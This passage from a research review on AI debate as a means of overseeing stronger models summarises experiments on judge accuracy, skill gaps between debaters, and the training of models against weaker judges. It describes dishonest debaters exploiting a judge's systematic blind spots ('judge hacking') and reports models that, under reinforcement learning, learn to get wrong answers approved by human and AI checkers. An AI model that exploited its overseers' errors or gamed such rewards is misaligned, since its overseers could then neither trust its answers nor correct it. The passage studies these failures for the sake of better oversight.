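| 1 | 99 | 1 in 4 | 17 | 16% |
| 2 | 9,801 | 1 in 16 | 72 | 52% |
| 3 | 970,299 | 1 in 64 | 293 | 95% |
| 5 | about 9.5 billion | 1 in 1,024 | 4,714 | nearly 100% |

Checking 293 statements instead of 970,299 saves a lot of work. But with more levels, true alarms become rarer and harder to tell from the judge's mistakes. At three levels, a lying Alice might lose only 1.6% of debates, while an honest Alice would lose 1% through the judge's errors alone. The judge could compare these rates over thousands of debates, but at five levels a lie might be caught only 0.1% of the time. An error rate that is harmless in the dispute over 1,024 steps can therefore make the judge useless here, because in that dispute Bob knew where to look.

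Cleverer rules would not remove most of this need for human judgement. Li and colleagues also prove that if ρ is the minimum sensitivity at every level and all the final statements are different, Bob and the judge together must consult human judgement at least (1 − 2ε)ρ^d times to keep their error rate to at most ε. With three levels (d = 3), a ρ of 4 and an error rate of 1%, that is 63 times. This lower bound applies when Bob can learn whether a statement is true only by consulting human judgement, so it doesn't contradict the 13 bits in the earlier example, where Bob had unlimited power and could go straight to the false step.

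Li and colleagues defend the ban on fragile arguments by saying that people should distrust any conclusion that depends on many uncertain judgements and fails if any one of them is wrong. That is sensible advice about social science evidence, but it is less helpful for a long proof or a large program, where a single error can invalidate the whole.

### When the judge's errors follow a pattern

The errors in the table are random, so a liar can't plan for them. A systematic error is worse because a debater can learn where it is. Suppose the judge in the dispute over 1,024 steps multiplies correctly but firmly believes that 7 × 8 is 54. This judge might do very well on a test of ordinary multiplications, but Alice can put her false step where that product comes up. Bob correctly leads the judge to that step in ten halvings, and the judge rules against him because of the false belief.

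*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* anticipated this in 2019, when it warned that a debater might find a "bug" in the human judge. *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) uses "judge hacking" to mean winning by exploiting the judge's errors. According to Carro and colleagues, it shows that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and argues that a judge needs to be reliable on the worst claims a debater can steer towards, not just on average. A judge's score on typical questions is therefore weak evidence of safety, since a trained debater will not choose typical questions.

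If Bob knows about the blind spot, he may be able to avoid it by asking the judge to add up seven eights instead. This replaces one step that the judge gets wrong with several that the judge gets right. In Irving and Askell's informal trial, however, the honest debater didn't know what the judge had misunderstood.

Voudouris, Witte and Akata suggest that a diverse jury could reduce the danger. If three judges each err independently 10% of the time, a majority of them errs only 2.8% of the time. But if all three believe that 7 × 8 is 54, the majority is wrong whenever a case depends on that product, and adding more judges who believe the same doesn't help. Copies of one AI model are especially likely to share their mistakes. Open questions include how best to choose a jury, whether its members should discuss the case, how much weight their confidence should get, and whether people and AI models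 should sit together. Early tests of such panels have had mixed results.

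## When one advocate is better than the other

A diverse jury may reduce the judge's errors, but it doesn't narrow the skill gap between the advocates. The theorems about debate assume that both sides play perfectly, but real advocates differ in skill. This gap does little harm when the better advocate is right, but it is worrying when a skilled liar faces a weaker honest opponent.

### Lawyers assigned by chance

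Much of the evidence about human advocates comes from courts. A lawyer who wins often may attract clients with strong cases, so researchers look for places that assign lawyers by chance. Abrams and Yoon (2007), in *The Luck of the Draw*, compared 76 lawyers across 11,866 felony cases at the public defender's office in Las Vegas, which assigned the cases at random. Clients of a lawyer at the 90th percentile of ability went to prison or jail 14 percentage points less often than clients of a lawyer at the 10th, and their expected sentences were 1.2 months shorter.

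Nobody knows the right outcome of these cases, so the study can't show which lawyers brought the courts closer to it. But because the cases were assigned at random, we can roughly estimate the minimum error rate. On average, the two lawyers' clients should have deserved prison equally often. Suppose 40% of each group deserved prison, but 33% of one group and 47% of the other were sent there. Then at least 7% of the outcomes in each group were wrong. If a different share deserved prison, the two error rates would still add up to at least 14 percentage points, an average of 7. The true error rate could be much higher, because wrongly imprisoning one client and wrongly sparing another cancel out in the totals.

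Some of these differences probably have little to do with persuading a judge. Abrams and Yoon cite an estimate that about 90% of criminal cases end in guilty pleas, and they found signs that the lawyers they studied differed in how they bargained with prosecutors.

*Attorney Value-Added and Racial Disparities in the Criminal Justice System* (Mikdash, Hoekstra and Oh, 2026) found a smaller effect in Travis County, Texas, where defendants who can't afford a lawyer get one from a rotating list. It compared 180 of these lawyers on 20,895 minor charges, 53% of which ended in dismissal. Moving from a lawyer at the 10th percentile to one at the 90th raised the chance of dismissal by 6 percentage points. The lawyer's quality mattered about twice as much for Black defendants as for white ones, and cases with more legal ambiguity accounted for the difference. This fits the idea that an advocate's skill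 matters most when the facts do little to settle the case.

A judge who wanted to adjust for the skill gap between two lawyers would struggle to estimate it from their credentials. In Las Vegas, clients of lawyers with ten years in the office got sentences 17% shorter than clients of first-year lawyers, and the law school a lawyer had attended made no detectable difference. In Travis County, the better lawyers had less experience and were less likely to have attended a top law school.

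Two other studies compare salaried public defenders with private lawyers whom the court appoints. In Philadelphia, one in five poor murder defendants is randomly assigned a public defender. Anderson and Heaton, in *How Much Difference Does the Lawyer Make?*, found that having a public defender lowered the murder conviction rate by 19% and the chance of a life sentence by 62%. Shem-Tov, in *Make or Buy?*, compared co-defendants in San Francisco who had different types of lawyer. Those with public defenders were 22% less likely to go to prison. This comparison comes close to having two advocates of different quality argue the same case, although co-defendants may have done different things. Differences in pay and resources may explain part of both results, so neither result measures skill alone.

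### Experiments with a known right answer

In a laboratory, the experimenter knows who ought to win and can count the judge's mistakes. Block and colleagues (2000) tested two trial procedures in *An Experimental Comparison of Adversarial Versus Inquisitorial Procedural Regimes*. In the adversarial procedure, the opposing parties controlled the evidence, and a referee listened and decided. In the inquisitorial procedure, the referee ran the inquiry and the parties were only witnesses.

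The better procedure depended on what each party knew. When only the party who deserved to lose knew the damaging fact, the inquisitorial procedure uncovered it more often and produced more accurate decisions. When the party who deserved to win had a clue about what the other was hiding, the adversarial procedure did better. The parties differed in information rather than ability, but a less able advocate could have the same trouble, since an honest debater who can't find the flaw is in much the same position as a party who doesn't know what the other is hiding.

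Block and Parker later examined the trials in which the hidden fact never came out. The inquisitorial referees were more accurate in these too, while the adversarial referees were more likely to split the money equally. A judge in an AI debate usually has to choose one answer, so it can't compromise in this way.

For comparison, two experiments used equally informed advocates. In *Nothing But the Truth?*, Boudreau and McCubbins (2008) paid people 50 cents for each two-option maths problem they got right and charged them 50 cents for each they got wrong. Before each problem, two participants saw the correct answer and told the others which option to choose. One gained when the listeners were right and the other had the opposite interest, but the listeners didn't know which was which.

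The listeners still did better than people working alone, mainly because both advisers often told the truth. Listeners seem to have assumed that two rival advisers who agreed must be right. In another version, the advisers always disagreed but could give reasons, and the listeners improved even more. The reasons must have helped, because the advisers were no more truthful than before.

*Competition in the Courtroom* (Boudreau and McCubbins, 2009) compared listeners with high and low scores on a standard maths test. When the advisers gave only their answers, weaker listeners still did worse than stronger ones. This gap closed when the advisers exchanged reasons, when they faced a small fine for lying, or when there was a small chance that someone would check their statements. These measures did less to close the gap between decisions on hard and easy problems. The experimenters picked both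 advisers at random from the same pool and showed both the answer, so neither side had a consistent advantage. The results are therefore encouraging about weaker judges, but they don't show what happens when the liar argues better.

### Separate ratings for true and false answers

With AI debaters, researchers can have the same advocate argue both sides of a question with a known answer. Khan and colleagues did this in 2024 with 20 debaters based on four language models. They varied the debaters' skill by having some write several replies and use the most persuasive, and others revise their replies after criticism. GPT-4 Turbo was the judge.

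Debaters generally had higher Elo ratings when arguing for right answers than for wrong ones, and this truth advantage was larger for the more persuasive debaters. Its size follows from how often the right side wins between equals. When both sides used GPT-4 Turbo and picked the best of 16 replies, the judge chose the right answer 75.6% of the time. The Elo formula turns this into a truth advantage of

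400 × log₁₀(0.756 / 0.244)

or about 196 points.

Kenton and colleagues ran a similar tournament with five debaters and a wider range of questions. All five again did better when they argued for the correct answer. This advantage seemed to grow slightly with skill on questions about a text that the judge couldn't see, but there was no clear trend on the other questions. They used 500 instead of 400 in the Elo formula, so their ratings need converting before comparison with the 196 points.

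Their debaters made only simultaneous opening statements, so they could not answer each other. The truth advantage in that tournament therefore can't have come from refuting lies, which is the main reason for having a second advocate. True answers may have been easier for the models to support. The models may also have been bad at lying, since their developers had trained them to be honest. Both tournaments used models that are now several generations old, and newer ones may be better at defending false answers.

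### How large a lead cancels the truth

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that being right is always worth T Elo points and that the liar is L points better overall. The honest debater's chance of winning is then

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((L − T)/400))

Each side wins half the time if L equals T, and the liar wins more often if L is larger. Some economists model trials similarly, giving the party in the right an advantage that the other side can overcome by spending more.

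The table uses T values of 200, close to the 196 points above, and 60. In the last column, the stronger debater is equally likely to be right or wrong.

| Stronger debater's lead | Honest weaker side wins, T = 200 | Honest weaker side wins, T = 60 | Right verdicts overall, T = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76% | 59% | 76% |
| 100 | 64% | 44% | 74% |
| 200 | 50% | 31% | 70% |
| 300 | 36% | 20% | 65% |
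| 400 | 24% | 12% | 60% |

The last column shows that a skill gap lowers the judge's overall accuracy even when the stronger debater is honest half the time. A 400-point lead raises the share of right verdicts by 21 percentage points, from 76% to 97%, when the stronger debater is honest, but lowers it by 52 points, to 24%, when the stronger debater is lying. As the lead grows further, overall accuracy falls towards 50%.

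The illustration keeps T fixed, but Khan and colleagues found that stronger debaters had larger truth advantages, so a skilled liar would lose more by arguing for the wrong answer. If each debater's overall rating lies halfway between its two separate ratings, T in an unequal match is the average of the two debaters' truth advantages. The stronger debater's truth advantage would then have to grow by two points for every extra point of lead to keep the weaker honest debater from falling further behind. Their tournament doesn't test this well because it mostly paired debaters of similar rank, so it included few matches between a strong liar and a weak honest debater.

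### Unequal AI debaters

Cao and Zhao (2025), in *Pretraining on the Test Set Is No Longer All You Need*, included debates between models of unequal skill. They had eleven models debate one another on 50 academic questions. Each pair debated every question twice, swapping sides the second time. One model defended the official answer, and the other had to propose a different answer and argue for it. GPT-4o judged the debates without access to the official answer. If it still couldn't decide after five rounds, the defender won.

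That rule favoured the official answer, yet Mistral 7B won only 10% of its debates when defending that answer against DeepSeek V3, the most successful debater. Llama 3.1 8B won 22% of its debates against DeepSeek V3 when defending the official answer and 12% when attacking it. In the simple model above, Llama's two win rates correspond to a lead of about 283 points for DeepSeek V3 and a truth advantage of only 63 points.

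The official answer won 22% of the 50 debates in which Llama defended it and 88% of the 50 in which DeepSeek V3 did. That is 55% overall, only slightly better than a coin toss. Skill outweighed truth in this pairing, since 22% is clearly below half. With so few debates, though, the truth advantage could be anywhere from zero to about 150 points.

The judge's instructions may explain part of the difference between 63 points and 196. Cao and Zhao told the judge to pick the stronger case, regardless of which answer was correct. The attacker could also choose whichever falsehood was easiest to defend, while the wrong answers in the 2024 tournaments were fixed in advance. A judge trying to find the truth might have done better, but these results are still evidence against the researchers' suggestion that rhetoric without substance stops working on difficult questions.

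Knowing more of the answers did little to help the weaker advocate. Cao and Zhao trained a copy of Llama on the 50 test questions, which raised its score when answering alone from 50% to 82%. The trained copy won 26% of its debates against DeepSeek V3 as defender and 6% as attacker, changes small enough to be due to chance. Mixtral 8×7B answered only 38% of the questions correctly alone, but won more debates than three models that scored between 48% and 56%. A test of knowledge may therefore not show which of two advocates is stronger.

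### Ranking debaters is not finding the truth

In another experiment, Cao and Zhao had seven judges each rule on 600 debates among the same four models. Six of the judges, including Llama 3.1 8B, which was weaker than the two best debaters, ranked the four in the same order. The researchers conclude that weaker judges can reliably evaluate stronger models. The seventh and weakest judge, Mistral 7B, gave every debater between 149 and 151 wins out of 300, and so could not tell them apart.

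Mistral 7B failed as a judge because it couldn't give its verdicts in the required format, so the failure is weak evidence of how well it understood the arguments. The software awarded these debates to the defender by default. Since the defender always had the official answer, Mistral 7B was scored as right on almost every question, even though its results were useless for ranking debaters.

A judge who consistently rewards skill will choose the wrong answer when a much better advocate defends it, so agreement about who argues better is not evidence that judges can find the right answer.

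When both sides use the same model, neither is more skilled overall, but one copy can still argue worse than the other on a particular question. Kenton and colleagues examined 24 debates that their strongest judge got wrong, and blamed three of the errors on poor arguments by the honest debater. In six others, the question was ambiguous, and the dishonest debater won by choosing an interpretation that suited its answer. Training can also make the sides unequal again if one improves faster, for instance when a critic learns to overpower the model it criticises.

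## Debates between strong models before a weaker judge

When one model plays both debaters, the main remaining skill gap is between the debaters and the judge. Several teams have measured how often a weaker judge picks the right answer in this setup. They instructed existing models to debate but did not train them to win, so the results don't cover anything a model might learn from being rewarded for persuading judges.

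### Judges who could not see the text

In the earliest experiments, the judge mainly lacked information. In 2022, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues had people debate questions from QuALITY, a reading test about long stories, in front of human judges. According to Kenton and colleagues, the debates did not significantly improve the judges' accuracy, whether each debater had one turn or two. In 2023, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues let the debaters read a story that the judges could not see. Debate helped the judges when the debaters were strong humans, but not when they were GPT-4, which may not have been good enough at finding the passages the judges needed.

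Khan and colleagues got debate to work with AI debaters in 2024. The table shows the results for debates by GPT-4 Turbo, using the best of 16 replies. The judge read three rounds totaling at most 900 words.

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| AI model | 48% | 54% | 76% |

A model judge that could read the whole story scored 92.5%, so debate recovered about 62% of the accuracy the model lost by not seeing it. People who can read the story score about 89% on QuALITY's hard questions, and probably more on the ones chosen here, so the human judges were nearly as accurate as people who had the text. However, the researchers had kept only 21 of 30 recruits as judges, based on how well they agreed with one another and explained their verdicts.

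The model judge was 54% accurate with consultancy, barely above the 50% it would have scored by believing every consultant. More persuasive models made the judge more accurate in debate but less accurate in consultancy.

### Questions with nothing hidden

Kenton and colleagues ran the comparison on nine sets of questions, with 128 questions from each. Three sets came with an article that only the debaters could read. In five others, on subjects such as mathematics, logic and general knowledge, the judge could see everything the debaters could. Gemini 1.5 Pro played both debaters, and four models served as judges. The table compares how each judge did with debate and when answering alone without the article.

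| Judge | Article hidden | Nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Slightly better |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No detectable difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Better | Worse |

Most of the benefit disappeared once the judge could see everything. Even the gain for GPT-3.5 is weak evidence, because the p-value was 0.037 and GPT-3.5 was one of four judges. Gemini 1.5 Pro was the only judge on the ninth set, which used images, and debate made no detectable difference there.

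The two judges that got worse probably did so for different reasons. Gemma 7B was the weakest, and the researchers suspect that it was too weak to make much use of a debate. Gemini 1.5 Pro was judging copies of itself, so the debaters had little knowledge that it lacked, and half of what it read was an argument for the wrong answer. Unfamiliarity with the task may also have hurt all four judges, since developers mostly train models to answer questions directly rather than weigh up debates.

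More debate did not help either. Cutting the debates from three rounds to one had no significant effect on accuracy.

In the "open" versions, where the model picks the side it believes, judges trusted a lone consultant about equally whether its pick was right or wrong. Adding an opponent helped them reject many more of the wrong picks, but they also rejected a few more of the right ones. Whether this improves overall accuracy depends on how often the stronger model is right. If it is right 90% of the time, losing 5 points of accuracy on its right answers cancels out a gain of 45 points on its wrong ones. When nothing was hidden from the judge, open debate and open consultancy gave about the same overall accuracy.

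### Checking a stronger model's own answers

All these questions came with two options, but a judge of a real AI system usually has to approve or reject a single answer. Elasky and colleagues tested this single-answer setting with 976 programming problems and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, in which a solver must infer a pattern from examples and produce a grid with every cell correct. The stronger model proposed an answer and defended it. In debate, it also acted as the critic. The judge saw both the problem and the answer.

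Accuracy can be misleading here. Suppose 75 of 100 answers are right. A judge who approves everything is 75% accurate and completely useless. The researchers therefore used a score called macro-F1. It starts with a separate F1 score for each kind of answer:

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

In the score for right answers, approving a right answer is a hit, approving a wrong one is a false alarm, and rejecting a right one is a miss. In the score for wrong answers, rejecting a wrong answer is a hit, rejecting a right one is a false alarm, and approving a wrong one is a miss. Macro-F1 is the average of the two scores. The judge who approves everything gets 0.86 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones, which averages 0.43. A judge who approves 70 of the 75 right answers and rejects 15 of the 25 wrong ones gets 0.90 and 0.67, which averages 0.78.

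In the table, each pair under "Solo accuracy" gives the stronger model's percentage first. The last column shows how often the judge did its own checking in a sample of correct verdicts.

| Stronger model / judge | Solo accuracy | Correct verdicts, consultancy → debate | Change in macro-F1 | Judge checked, consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / 35B (code) | 73.7% / 65.2% | 80.5% → 87.9% | +14.0 points | 99% → 98% |
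| Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash (puzzles) | 62.5% / 12.5% | 80.8% → 91.7% | +14.0 points | 88% → 91% |
| Opus 4.6 / 4.5 (puzzles) | 60.5% / 28.8% | 69.7% → 80.7% | +15.7 points | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B / 20B (code) | 67.7% / 59.0% | 81.9% → 83.1% | +1.4 points | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B (code) | 65.2% / 52.0% | 76.4% → 77.6% | −0.2 points | 67% → 53% |

Debate helped in the first three pairs. The gain in the first pair fell to 7.3 points when the researchers simplified the judge's instructions, so they gave the overall range as 7 to 16 points. The changes in the last two pairs could be due to chance, though the experiments could have missed a real gain of up to about 3 to 5 points.

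Most of the improvement came from judges rejecting more wrong answers. The Gemini judge approved 49% of wrong answers with consultancy and 22% with debate. For the larger Qwen pair, the share fell from about 61% to 33%, and for Opus from 70% to 47%. These are large improvements, but judges that still approve 22% to 47% of wrong answers with debate are far from reliable.

### When a critic helps

Elasky and colleagues propose that debate helps when the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checks the criticism rather than just summarising it as testimony.

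The researchers' published counts imply that in the three successful pairs, the critic's macro-F1 was roughly 12 to 19 points higher than that of a judge that saw only the answer. The critic led by just 0.7 points in the smaller Qwen pair and was slightly behind in the gpt-oss pair. The researchers also considered whether debate works when the stronger model is better at checking answers than at producing them. The stronger model was better at checking in all five pairs, so this could not explain why only three benefited.

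One of the programming problems shows how a critic can help a judge check a program. The task was to build a tree, a branching diagram, in which the sizes of all the branches add up to a requested total. With n points, the smallest possible total is 2n − 1, but the proposed program refused only totals below n. Without a critic, the judge reran the examples from the problem, added one trivial case and approved the program. When the critic pointed out the true minimum, the judge made up a test with three points, for which the minimum is 5, and saw that the program returned a total of 5 when asked for less.

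A gpt-oss judge failed at a similar task. The program gave the wrong output when the input was zero, and the critic said so. The judge wrote a table that wrongly showed the program having a special rule for zero, and approved the program with 99% confidence.

The evidence for the second part of the condition is weaker. An AI model, Claude Opus, decided which verdicts involved real checking, and nobody compared its ratings with a person's. The two unsuccessful pairs also failed both parts of the condition, so the experiment can't show whether failing only one would be enough to make debate fail. A judge that copied the critic would get exactly the critic's score, and the judges in the successful pairs came within 3 points of it. Their scores therefore don't prove that they did more than copy, although their high rates of checking suggest it.

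In practice, the critic's errors limited how many wrong answers the judge caught. The Opus critic and its judge each accepted about half of the wrong answers, while the Gemini critic and its judge each accepted 22%. These critics were giving their own opinion, so the results don't show how the judges would perform with a critic that was trying to mislead them.

Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement. In the successful pairs, removing the later rebuttals changed at most 6% of verdicts. Giving the judge more to read did not alone explain the benefit. Adding a second consultant that defended its own answer made no detectable difference in the larger Qwen pair and lowered the judge's score by 5.6 points in the smaller one.

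### A stronger judge needs the critic less

In another test, Elasky and colleagues changed only the skill gap. They reused the debates from the larger Qwen pair but replaced the judge with the 122-billion-parameter model that had done the debating. The table shows macro-F1, with differences calculated before rounding.

| Judge | Consultancy | Debate | Benefit of debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 0.692 | 0.833 | 0.140 |
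| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.805 | 0.837 | 0.033 |

The critic's benefit fell by about three quarters because the stronger judge could find more of the errors by itself, not because debate got worse. With a critic, the smaller judge did about as well as the larger one.

Part of the original 0.140 benefit of debate came from the judge's instructions, which told it to distrust the proposer's defence and look for an input that would break the program. This seems to have made the smaller judge invent faults. In one debate, both sides correctly described how a program worked, but the judge rejected it over a bug that a line of the code prevented. With simpler instructions, the smaller judge's consultancy score rose to 0.774 and the benefit of debate fell to 0.073. With the larger judge as well, the benefit was 0.019, which could be chance. But the simpler instructions lowered every score for the gpt-oss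 judge.

With only five pairs, the type of task or the general quality of the models could also explain some of the pattern. Both puzzle pairs, which used leading commercial models, benefited, but only one of the three code pairs did.

### Human judges

Scalable oversight is ultimately meant to help human judges, and Carro and colleagues collected 507 judgments from people in five experiments. The questions covered ten scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror-image molecules. Each question offered two statements of similar length and detail. In the question about supersonic aircraft, one statement said that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which held back an existing market. The other said that the country funded exploratory research and then gave up because the flights were not viable.

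Participants chose a statement, read a debate or questioned a consultant, and chose again. Claude Opus 4.5 played the debaters and the consultant, writing up to 100 words per turn for three turns. The model had no source text or way to verify quotations, so a judge had to decide between two sets of unsupported claims.

| Procedure | People | Right before | Right after | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
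|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 16 people | 18 people |
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 19 people | 4 people |

Debate produced a statistically significant rise in accuracy. Consultancy, which uses a single adviser, did not improve accuracy, but it raised people's average confidence from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale.

The debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing, so it had more room to improve than the consultancy group. The two groups' final scores, 57.6% and 48.8%, are close enough that the difference could be chance.

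The low starting accuracy explains at most part of the gain. Of the 23 people who changed their answers, 19 moved to the right one. If they had changed at random, about 13 or 14 would have done so, because more people started out wrong. Two more groups in the same study, with 232 people in total, also read a debate and answered again before taking part in a group discussion. Their accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% and from 50.5% to 54.3%, although neither rise was significant alone. Across all 324 people in the three groups, accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%, so about 10 points is probably a better estimate of the gain than 16.

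In the main debate experiment, accuracy rose most among people who began with a false general belief about the topic, such as that supersonic aircraft had never flown reliably. Their accuracy on the specific question rose from 20% to 44% after the debate, while accuracy among people who began with a true general belief rose from 62% to 70%. Either change on its own could be due to chance.

In another group of 89 people, the second question was about a different statement on the same topic. Their accuracy rose from 50.6% before the debate to 58.4% after it, but this increase is too small to show that they had learned something they could apply elsewhere.

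### Judges with strong beliefs

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) chose COVID-19 as the topic because people have firm opinions about it. They selected 34 judges with mainstream views and 34 sceptics from 650 candidates. The judges assessed 121 factual claims, including one that homemade cloth masks block fewer bacteria and viruses than surgical masks. GPT-4o argued one side of a claim in one procedure and both sides in the other. It could cite reference sources, and the judges could ask questions. Each procedure produced 448 sessions of about 11 minutes.

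| Judges' views | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 56.0% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Mainstream and sceptical judges both gained about 7 points from debate, so strong beliefs did not stop it from working. Debate clearly outperformed consultancy only among mainstream judges. Sceptics also improved somewhat with consultancy, and debate's lead among them could be due to chance.

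Among judges who started with the right answer, only 49% kept it when the consultant argued against it. The figure was 39% for mainstream judges and 61% for sceptics. Perhaps people who trust official science also trust an articulate AI with citations, but the study did not test this. Mainstream judges moved from right to wrong in 22.9% of consultancy sessions, compared with 8.6% of sessions with an opponent present.

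Rahman and colleagues also used AI models as judges. After debate, GPT-4o was right 69.8% of the time and the much smaller Qwen 2.5 7B 70.7%, about the same as human judges. When GPT-4o played characters modelled on the human participants, it was right 77% to 79% of the time. In these scores, a correct answer counts the same whether the model already knew it or learned it from the debate.

### Model judges on the same questions

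Carro and colleagues avoided that problem by asking model judges for their answers both before and after the debate, as they had with people.

| Judge | Right before debate | Right after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.4% | 62.8% |
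| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 68.2% | 58.6% |

All three small models lost accuracy, though only Gemma's loss and GPT-5.2's gain were statistically significant. Gemma did no better than chance on questions it had mostly answered correctly before reading anything. Consultancy also reduced accuracy, from 84.4% to 76.6% for Claude Sonnet 4, the only model judge tested with it.

### Why people gained more than models

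High starting scores may have limited how much the stronger models could improve. Gemini 3 Flash could gain at most 7 points. But high starting scores can't explain why accuracy fell, and the small models got worse even though they could have gained 26 to 32 points.

To give models a starting point more like people's, Carro and colleagues instructed each one to hold a general belief about the topic, true in half the trials and false in the other half. This brought the five larger models down to between 50% and 54% before the debate. Gemini 2.5 Pro then rose by about 10 points and GPT-4o by 7. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash moved by less than 2, even though they also had room for a large gain.

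Telling a model to hold a belief is also a poor substitute for using a judge who really holds it. GPT-5.2 could answer 85% of the questions correctly on its own. When told to hold a false belief, it was right 17% of the time before the debate and 6% after it. When told to hold a true one, its accuracy rose from 86% to 99%. It may have used the debate to help it play the assigned role. Its instructions, which people with false beliefs did not have, told it to answer from the assigned perspective but also to change its mind if the reasons were strong enough. Models may have resolved that conflict in different ways.

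The order of the arguments explains much of the small models' results. Every debate appeared in two versions, one with the argument for the true statement first and one with it second. Llama was right 83% of the time when the true argument came first and 42% when it came second, compared with 68% and 27% for Gemma. Gemma therefore chose the first argument 68% of the time when it was true and 73% when it was false, so its verdicts contained no useful information about the truth. Llama still favoured true arguments, but its preference for whichever came first hid much of this. The researchers found no such bias when they compared the two orders with Claude Sonnet 4 under instructed beliefs.

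Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and less when the judge has to revise an existing belief. The model judges had probably seen most of the relevant facts in training, so the debate added little for them except a well-written argument for the wrong answer. Most of the human judges had never heard these facts, so even a short debate could teach them something.

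Results from Qwen 2.5 7B offer some support for this. It lost about 10 points in these debates, where neither side had documents to cite. In the COVID-19 experiments, where the debaters did have documents, it scored 19 points higher with debate than with consultancy. The questions and the measure of success also differed, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Missing knowledge does not explain everything, because people also seem to have judged debates more accurately than the model did. In the hidden-story experiments of Khan and colleagues, neither the human nor the model judges could look up the answer, but people were right 88% of the time after a debate and the model 76%. People had also started 12 points ahead, so debate improved both by 28 points. They differed more clearly in consultancy, which raised people's accuracy by 18 points and the model's by only 6.

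### What the results say about the size of the gap

In the experiments by Kenton and colleagues where nothing was hidden from the judge, debate helped only a judge of intermediate skill. The weakest judge and the judge that matched the debaters both did worse with debate. Carro and colleagues see a similar pattern in their results. They suggest that Claude Sonnet 4 may have been too close in skill to the debater to benefit, and the small models too weak to assess its arguments. They call this interpretation tentative because they did not directly vary the skill gap between debater and judge.

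The human judges don't fit a single scale of this kind. Before the debate, they answered 48.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 72.3% for Gemma. By that measure they had the widest gap of all, yet their accuracy rose after the debate while Gemma's fell sharply. Judges' accuracy before the debate measured their knowledge but not their ability to weigh arguments.

How much a judge gains from debate is also a poor guide to its reliability. Debate added almost nothing for the strongest Qwen judge, which could already find most errors, and nothing for the gpt-oss judge, which didn't check the critic's claims. A wider gap in solo accuracy between debater and judge didn't always mean worse verdicts either. Gemini 3 Flash was 50 points behind its debater at solving puzzles, and Opus 4.5 was 32 points behind. Yet after debate, Gemini 3 Flash gave the right verdict 92% of the time and Opus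 4.5 81%, mainly because the Gemini critic missed far fewer wrong answers.

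## Training a model against a weaker judge

A judge that gives the right verdict 92% of the time can become unreliable, without changing, if developers use its verdicts to train the model it judges. They usually do this with reinforcement learning, in which the model answers, the judge scores the answers, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. This cycle often repeats for hundreds of steps or more.

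The training algorithm receives only the judge's scores, so a wrong answer that the judge approves earns the same reward as an approved right one. Suppose a judge approves 90% of right answers and 20% of most wrong ones, but 95% of wrong answers with a certain confident tone. If only one answer in a hundred has that tone, the judge does well on a test. But those answers score best, so training makes them more common and the judge's error rate rises. This can happen without the model intending to deceive.

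### Convincing without being correct

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) showed this with human judges in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually relies on automatic ratings that imitate people's, because having people rate every answer would take too long. The researchers trained small models, with 7 billion parameters, to answer questions about long passages or to write programs. People with relevant experience then checked answers from before and after training, without knowing which were which. They had three minutes for each passage question and ten for each program.

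| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, imitating ratings of similar answers | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages, imitating general chatbot ratings | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, passing two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' correctness barely improved. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models improved, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed rewards caused the problem, not reinforcement learning itself. These small models were hardly more capable than the people checking them, so the judges were probably limited mainly by time.

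AI judges can also fail without a skill gap. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had models judge their own answers to school maths problems and trained them on those verdicts. In the main experiment, a model with 4 billion parameters had to answer without reasoning step by step, which kept its accuracy low. The share of its answers that were approved rose from 72% to 94%, while its accuracy stayed at about 20%. In a version with reasoning, the model was right about 84% of the time before training, and approval was only 9 percentage points above accuracy afterwards. Approval can't exceed accuracy by more than the share of wrong answers, so this inflation is most dangerous on questions the model usually gets wrong.

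The wrong answers also fooled judges that were not used in the training. A model with 14 billion parameters approved 77% of them, up from 57% before training. A jury of models from three different families, which approved an answer only if all three agreed, still approved 55%, up from 44%.

Making the judge commit to its own answer first worked much better. The judge approved 72% of wrong answers when Zhou merely told it to rework the problem, but only about 1% when it had to commit first. This mainly protects judges who can already solve the problem. If a judge works independently and approves only answers that match its own, it can't approve wrong answers more often than it makes mistakes itself. For a judge that gets 90% of problems wrong, that limit is 90%, which is almost no protection.

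### Training a critic alongside the model

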